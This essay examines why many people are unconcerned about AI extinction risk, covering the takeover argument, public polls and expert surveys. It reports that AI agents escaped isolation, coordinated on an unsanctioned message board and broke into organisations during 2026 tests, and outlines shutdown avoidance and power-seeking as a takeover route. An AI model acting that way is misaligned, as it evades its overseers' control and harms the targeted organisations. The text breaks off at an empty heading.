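# Why Many People Are Not Worried About AI Extinction: Risk Perception, Motivated Reasoning and the Comparison with Death

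## What complacency about AI extinction risk means

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. Some authors, and many surveys, also count outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI's *The Problem* describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. Many other people who build, study or regulate AI say they are not worried. Those who share the signatories' alarm often attribute this to psychology, and some call it complacency. Here, complacency means worrying or acting less than one's own stated beliefs would warrant.

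The argument for the danger, in outline, is that AI companies are trying to build systems that can do any intellectual work a human can do, and progress need not stop at the human level. Once AI systems carry out much of the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement could speed up the next, a process the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. A system that can complete long and difficult projects has to keep working towards an outcome despite obstacles, which amounts to pursuing a goal. Being shut down would hinder almost any goal, while money, computing power and influence would help, so systems with very different goals would have reason to seek the same means. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Developers train neural networks on data rather than designing their inner workings, so they cannot at present give a system a chosen goal and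 confirm that it has that goal and no other. If a system far more capable than people had a goal that conflicted with theirs, it would have both a reason to take control and the ability to do so, and people might not survive the contest for resources.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has argued this case for two decades, and its research leadership puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Others accept the outline with much less confidence. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* calls the reasoning "suggestive but not watertight". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, restate it for scholars of international relations and record the objection that procurement and production would slow the use of even brilliant machine-made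 ideas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some current systems already use limited abilities to undermine human control in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about components of the danger, but does not consider current systems capable of causing a full loss of control.

### Four meanings of "not worried"

Someone who hears about AI extinction risk and says "I'm not worried" may mean that they believe the probability is low, feel no fear at the thought, rank other problems as more important, or do not intend to do anything about it. People combine these in many ways.

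Fear, for instance, can come years after belief. In *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* (Meindertsma and Ivanov), Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, recalls thinking about AI safety for seven years without feeling scared until near the end. Then he saw GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life. He cried every few days for about two months. GPT-4 was also new evidence, so his estimate of the danger may have changed too, but he is clear that he believed in the danger long before he felt afraid.

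People may rank AI extinction below other problems even if they think it fairly likely and worry about it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argue from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. A reader could agree, still think extinction fairly likely, and want governments to deal with the companies first. For the same reason, pollsters get different results when they ask how worried people are and when they ask which problems matter most to them.

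Inaction is the easiest of the four to observe but the hardest to interpret. PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* claims that most people who learn of the danger carry on as if they hadn't. Some of them may be frightened but see nothing useful to do. Inaction can also reduce worry. Igor Ivanov, the psychotherapist who talks with Meindertsma in the dialogue, was too ill to work on AI safety for a couple of months and noticed that he was thinking about the danger much less.

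A hypothetical accountant tells a pollster that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within 20 years. (Hinton has called that figure reasonable, and at another time put the risk above 50%.) She keeps paying into her pension, votes as she did before, and gives no time or money to the issue.

A 10% risk over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 0.5% a year, since 1 − 0.9^(1/20) ≈ 0.0053. PauseAI reasons that a 1% chance of eight billion deaths should weigh as much as the certain death of 80 million people, so the accountant's 10% should weigh as much as 800 million deaths. What she ought to do about the risk depends on how far her own effort would reduce it. If a year of her evenings lowered the probability by one in a billion, the expected saving would be eight lives (8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁹), and staying at home would be hard to defend. If it lowered the probability by one in a trillion, the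 expected saving would be 0.008 of a life, and she could probably do more good elsewhere. Neither calculation uses her 10% estimate. Having a pension is also consistent with that estimate, which leaves a 90% chance that AI will not have killed her before she needs it.

So she may be consistent. Or she may have picked 10% because it sounded moderate, and would never bet on it. Or she may agree that a letter to her representative is worth ten minutes, but never write it and change the subject whenever AI comes up. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term "implicatory denial" for accepting a fact but avoiding what it implies about how to act. "Complacent" clearly fits only this last case, but she would have given the pollster the same answer in all three.

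### Where a dismissive statement can come from

The accountant named a substantial risk, but many people who talk about AI extinction dismiss the risk entirely. Such a dismissal has at least six possible sources.

Some people are unworried because they have considered the risk and judged it low. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* grants that a superintelligent rogue AI could cause extinction, but examines how this might happen and judges it unlikely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) challenges one step in the argument for the risk. Classic versions of that argument need a strong form of instrumental convergence, and they seldom define "power". If power is just the ability to achieve a range of goals, a system might seek it out of a selfless wish to benefit humanity, and several possible meanings of "disempowerment" fall well short of catastrophe. Another objection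 is that a capable system would usually do better with behaviour tailored to its goal than with a general pursuit of power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) finds some merit in the objections but still concludes that the takeover argument should "at least be taken seriously". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs three of the sceptics' arguments and notes that they get plenty of media coverage but much less academic attention.

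"Complacent" is a poor description of someone who has worked through this material and put the risk of extinction at one in a million, because their lack of worry matches their estimate. A critic who calls them complacent assumes that the estimate is far too low, which is the point in dispute. This defence depends on the estimate, however. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths at one in a million, but 80 million at "only 1%". Someone who puts the risk at 1% and calls it negligible needs another reason for not worrying, such as a belief that nothing can be done.

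Other people have no estimate because they have never encountered the argument. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming as a newcomer that colleagues must have good reasons for their calm, but no longer believing this after ten years in the field. By 2012, the researcher writes, after several cycles of hype and disappointment, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They dismissed outsiders who raised the question as ignorant, though they often didn't know the arguments themselves. This is one insider's impression of the profession. Years of press coverage have presumably made more people in AI aware of the claim, but people can hear the claim without learning the argument for it.

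People can also seem unconcerned about a risk because they believe in it without feeling it. Ivanov lived in Russia before the invasion of Ukraine, and in the last days before it began he worked out that war was possible. He understood this "with logic, but not with my heart", and the war was still one of the strongest shocks of his life. Someone who thinks about AI this way might accept every step of the argument and still talk as if the risk didn't affect them.

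Complacency can also come from what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which people weigh evidence so as to reach a conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Ivanov's mother was aware of her wish, and told him that she wanted to believe he was wrong. Bengio has given a similar account of his own past, which PauseAI quotes. He found it hard, for his ego and for his feelings about his work, to accept that something he had built for decades might be dangerous, and he thinks he did not want to look at it closely. His account is useful, but he gave it after changing his mind, and his memory of why he used to disagree is weak evidence about why other people disagree today.

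Public dismissal of the risk may also hide private worry. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who said that it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". In *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, Critch writes that trying to get academics to agree on any written acknowledgement of the danger in 2018 was "like pulling teeth", because they were afraid of looking weird.

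Finally, some people expect AI to replace humanity and do not mind. Meindertsma attributes to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the view that AI will probably become the dominant form of life and that this is a good thing. Someone with this view may think an AI takeover is as likely as MIRI does. Meindertsma regards the attitude as a way of coping. It might be, but it is also a judgement about what is valuable, which a person could reach on reflection. Calling it coping without addressing that judgement is the same mistake as calling a low estimate complacent.

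Several of these can apply to one person at once, and a newspaper quotation rarely shows which. They call for different responses, though. Explaining the argument might move somebody who has never heard it but would do little for a manager who already privately accepts it.

### Origins of the psychological explanation

Psychological explanations of why people are calm about extinction predate the current generation of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), gave an early systematic account in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), a draft of which is dated 31 August 2006. He reviewed experiments on errors of judgement and asked how each error might distort estimates of a danger to all humanity, such as an engineered virus, nanotechnology or AI. People judge an event likely when examples come easily to mind, so they may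 underestimate the risk of extinction because nobody remembers one. The amount they will pay for a rescue barely rises with the number of lives at stake. They also look to bystanders to decide how to react, while the bystanders are doing the same.

He included himself. When he first thought about future technologies, he expected the greatest benefits from AI, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". He later recognised this as the affect heuristic, in which a good feeling about something lowers the risk people see in it. After he worked through the problems in detail, his hopes for AI stayed about the same, but he became worried. He also admitted that he had once given a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, a statement that now struck him as "complete gibberish".

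Yudkowsky's chapter observes that people who would be horrified by the destruction of Paris, or by a child's cancer, "will discuss the extinction of humanity with perfect calm", a remark that anticipates much of what others wrote later. He called this an anecdotal observation and added that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk yet existed. His material is most easily used to accuse people of bias, and he warned readers to show first where those people have the facts wrong: "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" Philosophers would call an accusation of bias on its own a debunking argument, because it challenges how a belief was formed without addressing whether it is true.

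Ten years later, many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, so when Critch drew up his own list of biases for a 2018 research agenda, he kept to effects that he thought had held up. They included the illusion of control, for which he cited a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, and people's tendency to think they are less at risk than their peers. He added that people can also overestimate the risks of a technology and so miss its benefits, though he did not think this was holding AI back. A prospective co-author had the passage on biases removed.

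The accounts that followed the public debate of 2023 are less academic. On LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, Ivanov listed five psychological reasons for dismissal and illustrated each with an invented character. A manager's career and his daughter's university fees depend on AI, and his press office would not forgive a frank answer. A scientist deals with every anxiety by denying its cause. A young researcher skips her slides on extinction after two confident speakers have reassured the audience. A podcast host cannot picture how the disaster would happen, and a software developer hears one overwrought alarmist and stops listening to all of them. Ivanov says that there are also rational arguments for dismissal, which he leaves aside. The characters make the reasons easy to understand, but because they are fictional, they cannot show how common each reason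 is.

PauseAI's page is a guide for campaigners that arranges similar material by obstacle: the danger is hard to bring up, believe, understand and act on. It adds the denial of death, an idea that psychologists have developed into terror management theory. PauseAI treats the danger as settled. It says that people who attribute the warnings to a conspiracy or a cult prefer a comforting story to the correct one, and it does not consider readers who have examined the argument and found it weak.

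All of these authors are themselves alarmed. They started out convinced that the danger is real and looked for reasons why others fail to see it, which makes them attentive to wishful thinking but less likely to notice a good objection. Meindertsma and Ivanov both call themselves "AI doomers", and Ivanov expects that two sceptics discussing the delusions of doomers would find a lot of interesting things. He says, for example, that he is an anxious person who tends to care about dangerous things, and that he might feel less need to act if he were calmer.

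## What the public says about the danger and how much it matters to them

When American pollsters asked about AI in the autumn of 2026, majorities said that they were concerned about human survival or saw a real risk to it. These answers differ from the calm about extinction that PauseAI, Ivanov and Yudkowsky all tried to explain in other people. Yet in November, according to one pollster, only about 1% of voters gave AI as the issue behind their vote.

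### The polls of autumn 2026

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on 30 September. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. It is easy to agree that something "could potentially" threaten survival, so people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 60% may both be somewhat concerned.

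Public First, a London research firm, asked 2,064 American adults about the size of the risk in an online poll for Politico on 13–15 September (margin of error 2.2 points). According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said that advanced AI was "almost certain" to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, for a total of 63%.

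The 17% are about 350 people. Taken literally, their answers make them roughly as pessimistic as the leadership of MIRI. Some of them may be, but others probably chose the strongest answer on the list to express alarm, and a few people in any online poll click without much thought. The Express Tribune also describes the risk as AI "eventually" destroying humanity. Since that wording gives no date, a person could think the outcome almost certain but expect it centuries from now.

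YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose between these two worries, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. The argument for AI takeover is about systems that pursue their own goals, which is the less common worry. Some of Quinnipiac's 73% may have had a terrorist or a hostile government in mind.

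In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is a large share of the country, but far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), many jobs disappearing (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%).

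### The break-ins of summer 2026

These polls followed an unusual few months for AI. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development. Public First started its interviews for Politico while these warnings were in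 the news.

The break-ins and warnings may have frightened people, but a single poll in September cannot show a change, and the earlier evidence is mixed. Quinnipiac asked one question both before and after the summer. In mid-March, when it surveyed 1,397 adults by phone, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and by September the figure was 53%. The big rise came before that. According to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. People's fear of extinction could have grown over the summer even though their fears for their daily lives stayed level.

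People were also worried about losing control of AI before the break-ins. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 in which around 60% of people were concerned about it. Quinnipiac's figure is higher, at 73%, but its poll asked about human survival rather than loss of control, and a change of wording can easily produce a 13-point difference.

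Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction were sincere, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. To show that the summer's events caused the worry, a pollster would need to have asked the same people the same question in June and September, and compared those who followed the news with similar people who did not.

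### A growing difference between liberals and conservatives

YouGov has the longest poll series on the subject. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, according to *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

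Difficulty in imagining extinction cannot explain that difference by itself, and neither can fear of death, since conservatives and liberals both face death. Politics is a more obvious explanation. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may have taken their cue from him. Liberals may have come to distrust an industry that they associate with his government. Or the groups may have changed, because people can start or stop calling themselves liberal in three years. In a poll that draws a new sample each time, this would look like a change of opinion about AI.

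The other polls also show a partisan difference, though its size depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. The breakdown that The Blaze published in *Poll* (2026) shows 17% of both groups choosing "almost certain", with the main difference at "significant" (26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters). CBS News concluded that views on AI don't closely follow age or party. That conclusion also covers jobs, regulation and medicine, which may be why it differs from YouGov's. Most Trump voters still see more than a slight risk, so being calm about extinction is not the norm in either party.

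### Where AI ranks among other problems

Pollsters use the word "salience" for how high an issue ranks among the problems that people name or vote on. An issue can worry nearly everyone and still have low salience.

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that these people ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The result suits their argument that campaigners should talk about jobs and children because extinction fails to move people, as it came last in the foundation's test of messages. But the survey was large, and they note that older surveys had found the same.

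Concern about AI may have risen since Seismic's poll. Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third of them put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. Zhang and Johnson write in *AI becomes a top global concern* that this placed it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, alongside job losses and misuse. However, the two polls are only loosely comparable. Public First let people choose several concerns and told them to look five years ahead, which favours a technology whose worst effects lie in the future. It also polled in about ten countries where Seismic did not.

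The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a harder test, because voters have many concerns but only one vote for each office. When exit pollsters asked voters to pick a single issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second, according to CBS News (2026). In a separate Associated Press voter poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of democracy, as the Romanian agency Mediafax reported in *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*.

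Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at a webinar that "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). He was speaking from memory or notes and did not give the question's wording or the other options, so the exact number deserves little weight. The low ranking agrees with a pre-election AP-NORC survey, which found the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

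Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, mattered much more at the polls. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called them "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, with voters approving 27 measures against data centres and rejecting 13 in favour of them.

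This was not clearly a vote about the dangers of AI, but some of the people closest to the campaigns saw a connection. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued at the webinar that wider anxieties about AI affected how people saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, said the voters he met weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control."

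When survey researchers asked 1,000 adults in August 2026 to explain in their own words why they opposed data centres, most of the reasons were local. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Thirteen per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, though some of them only wanted better regulation. A person who votes against a data centre because it is noisy would presumably vote the same way if AI posed no danger.

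### How the question changes the answer

Depending on what pollsters ask, AI is a concern for nearly three-quarters of Americans or a priority for almost none of them.

| What respondents had to do | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Say how concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Rate the risk of advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least moderate, 37% significant or almost certain | The Express Tribune |
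| Rate extinction alongside other risks of AI | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |
| Choose their top concerns for the next five years (15 countries) | Just over a third included AI development | Zhang and Johnson |
| Say what drove their vote | 1% AI | Mills |

The first three rows are about extinction and the last two are about AI in general, so if anything the table overstates how highly people rank extinction. The polls also differ in date, country and sample. A better way to measure the effect of wording would be to ask random halves of one sample different versions of a question. Still, Quinnipiac and ABC polled the same country only weeks apart, and public opinion rarely moves by 40 points that quickly.

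Several things raise the prompted figures. The pollster brings up a danger that the respondent may not have thought about for months, or at all. Agreeing that it is concerning is easy, and denying it can feel callous when the subject is everyone's death. The respondent also has no other risk to compare it with. When the list includes other risks, many people keep the strongest answer for those they find more likely.

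Answers about what to do depend just as much on the options pollsters offer. Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing development because AI is "good enough" and continuing because of the benefits, and 48% chose the pause against 31% for continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, including a slowdown. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely, because most think the United States needs it to compete. These polls could be used to report either that half the country wants a pause or that hardly anybody wants to stop. The consistent result is that most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly, which fits AP-NORC's finding that 64% think it is developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence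 is developing too fast*).

Questions about priorities distort opinion in the other direction. Suppose that all of 100 voters consider the economy their most important issue and AI their second. None will name AI if a pollster lets them name one issue, but all will if they can name two, even though their opinions are the same. Even a frightened voter also has little reason to choose a candidate based on AI if the candidates have similar policies on it. So Buchanan's 1% is compatible with widespread worry, and another answer from his own respondents supports this. When Cygnal asked them which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

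### Which kind of "not worried" fits the public

Most people in the Politico poll rated the risk of extinction from AI as at least moderate, so it is mostly wrong to describe the American public as "not worried" if that means they think the probability is low. They seem to regard extinction as a real possibility without necessarily expecting it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys up to 2025 in which the public considered catastrophic risks from AI unlikely, and many people still do. A quarter of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no concern about human survival, and two-thirds of ABC's did not call the risk of extinction high.

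Fear is harder to judge, since people who say they are "concerned" may be describing an opinion rather than a feeling. Chapman University asks Americans directly what they are afraid of, and it surveyed more than 1,200 people in spring 2026. *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (Popular Science, 2026) reports that 51.9% were afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7% of AI hurting the economy, compared with 61.1% who feared corrupt officials. AI ranked third, but with a margin of error of 3.79 points, it was nearly tied with several other fears. Its arrival in the top ten also doesn't show that fear has grown, because Chapman had never asked about AI before. The other AI fears in *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (Marketplace, 2026) concern the environment, work and personal relationships. Many people are afraid of AI, but most of these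 fears are about harms that wouldn't kill them.

Some evidence also suggests that people see AI as a danger to society more readily than as a danger to themselves. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers surveyed by Gallup in September 2026 worried that technology could make their own jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. A month later, 65% of adults in an ABC poll said there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. Both groups may be right, because many jobs can disappear while most workers keep theirs. Extinction would kill everyone, but someone used to thinking of AI as a problem for other people may not notice that this includes them.

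Most people want AI companies and the country to act on AI safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails. There is little evidence about what people do themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through an open letter calling for a pause, the CAIS statement and an international summit on AI safety. Their data predate 2026, and people can worry without searching for that phrase, but searches are one of the few measures that don't depend on what people tell pollsters.

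The meaning about priorities fits best, because much of the public takes the danger seriously but ranks other problems higher. Whether that is complacent depends on the person. Someone who sees a moderate risk of extinction in the distant future and votes on the price of food this year may be acting sensibly, particularly if neither candidate has a plan for AI. It is harder to say this of the one adult in six who calls the destruction of humanity almost certain. If they mean it and expect it in their lifetimes, it is odd that they put the economy first. Like the accountant, they may have exaggerated, they may see nothing on the ballot that would help, or they may be in what Cohen called implicatory denial.

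## What researchers, founders and politicians say

In December 2024, about half of the published AI researchers who answered one large survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. About a quarter gave 1% or less. It is harder to say how many founders and politicians are unworried, because most of the evidence about them comes from interviews, blog posts and speeches.

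### AI researchers

The best-known figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers. AI Impacts asked them how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction, or a loss of human power that was "similarly permanent and severe". Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

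Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 61%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five, 81 ÷ 5 = 16.2%. If the most pessimistic researcher changes her answer from 61% to 11%, the median stays at 5% but the mean falls to 6.2%. A few high answers can pull up the mean, and the real survey had plenty of them, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%.

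The median better shows how worried a typical researcher is. A government that does not know which researchers are right, and gives each of them equal weight, should use the mean. It would then plan for a risk of about 16%, even though at least half of the researchers put it at 5% or lower. Careless answers such as 90% also distort the mean more than the median. Journalists sometimes confuse the two, as IFLScience did when it reported 5% as the "mean prediction".

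AI Impacts carried out its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the same question had risen to 10%, from 5% the year before. The mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. If many people answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, the median can jump between them when a few people change their answers, so the doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion moved.

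The spread of the answers is more useful for judging how common calm is. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to. He is right about the probability, but the disagreement matters less for some decisions. One of his readers points out that a 2% or a 17% chance of extinction would call for great efforts to reduce the risk.

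Asking a chatbot may give a misleading impression of agreement. In November 2026, Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are plausibly repeating an average of what people have written, including published surveys.

The 2024 survey also has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, which left 1,580 after it removed those it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the true share of calm researchers is higher than the survey found. AI Impacts checked for this bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, but it could not know how worried the people who didn't reply were. Its 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the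 leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that framing the survey question around extinction in itself encourages alarm. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the method is. Other answers suggest that wording can matter a great deal. Respondents in 2024 gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when they were asked when every occupation could be automated. The two ideas are very similar, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers about extinction may be just as sensitive to phrasing, so the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight.

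Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. The American public was also more likely to express concern about extinction when asked about it directly than to raise it unprompted, so the 3% does not contradict the 10% median.

#### Opinion since the break-ins

All of those answers predate the summer of 2026. Cybernews ran a newer but much smaller online survey of 103 respondents on 1–9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% found it very plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Only 7.8% said it was not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to have a fairly good or very good effect on humanity in the long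 run. Some researchers must therefore see a plausible major risk and still expect things to go well. Those views are consistent if they think the risk is well below 50%.

Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers split almost evenly over which pace would make them most optimistic: 34% chose faster development, 29% the current pace and 34% a slower one. Opinion may have shifted towards caution, but Cybernews asked a different question, and even a random sample of 103 people has a margin of error of about ten points.

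The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, while a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number. Declining to give a number may sound unworried in an interview, but it is different from judging the risk to be low.

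The most alarming estimates come from current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that many colleagues privately feared AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of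 control in the very near term.

These people know the newest systems well, but they volunteered their opinions during a week of heavy publicity, and colleagues who thought the risk negligible had less reason to speak. Their alarm is also more specific than the headlines suggest. Hubinger is alarmed about what the companies may build next, but Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes him as saying that "the risk from present models is low".

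### Founders and executives

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has sounded both alarmed and calm. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and predicted the best world ever. In September 2026 he told his staff that he was open to slowing development, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

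Altman's beliefs may have changed less than his tone. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20% could truthfully say either that AI is the greatest threat to humanity or that he doesn't expect everyone to die, depending on which suited the occasion.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also changed what he emphasises. In October 2024 he published an essay on how well things could go with AI, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". On 12 September 2026 he called for a slower pace of development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. By then he had new evidence, including the break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that summer.

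Neither man had stopped building AI. That could be complacency, but each may believe his rivals would keep going if he stopped. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating Cold War nuclear arms treaties.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has been calm for longer, though his position has also shifted. When an interviewer asked him in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". By 2024 he was making the narrower claim that nothing his company or others would work on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risk. In September 2026, after Amodei's appeal, he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported.

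A company's chief executive doesn't necessarily speak for its senior staff. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, warned alongside an open letter in July 2026 that society might not be ready for the speed of progress, as ACS's *'Superhuman' AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports. At Microsoft, the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the CAIS statement on extinction in 2023. A few weeks later his chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.)

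Reporters quote these executives because their companies are huge, and the executives have a financial stake in what they say. Their statements show that both calm and alarm exist among the industry's leaders, but not how common either is among the thousands of founders of smaller AI companies.

### Politicians

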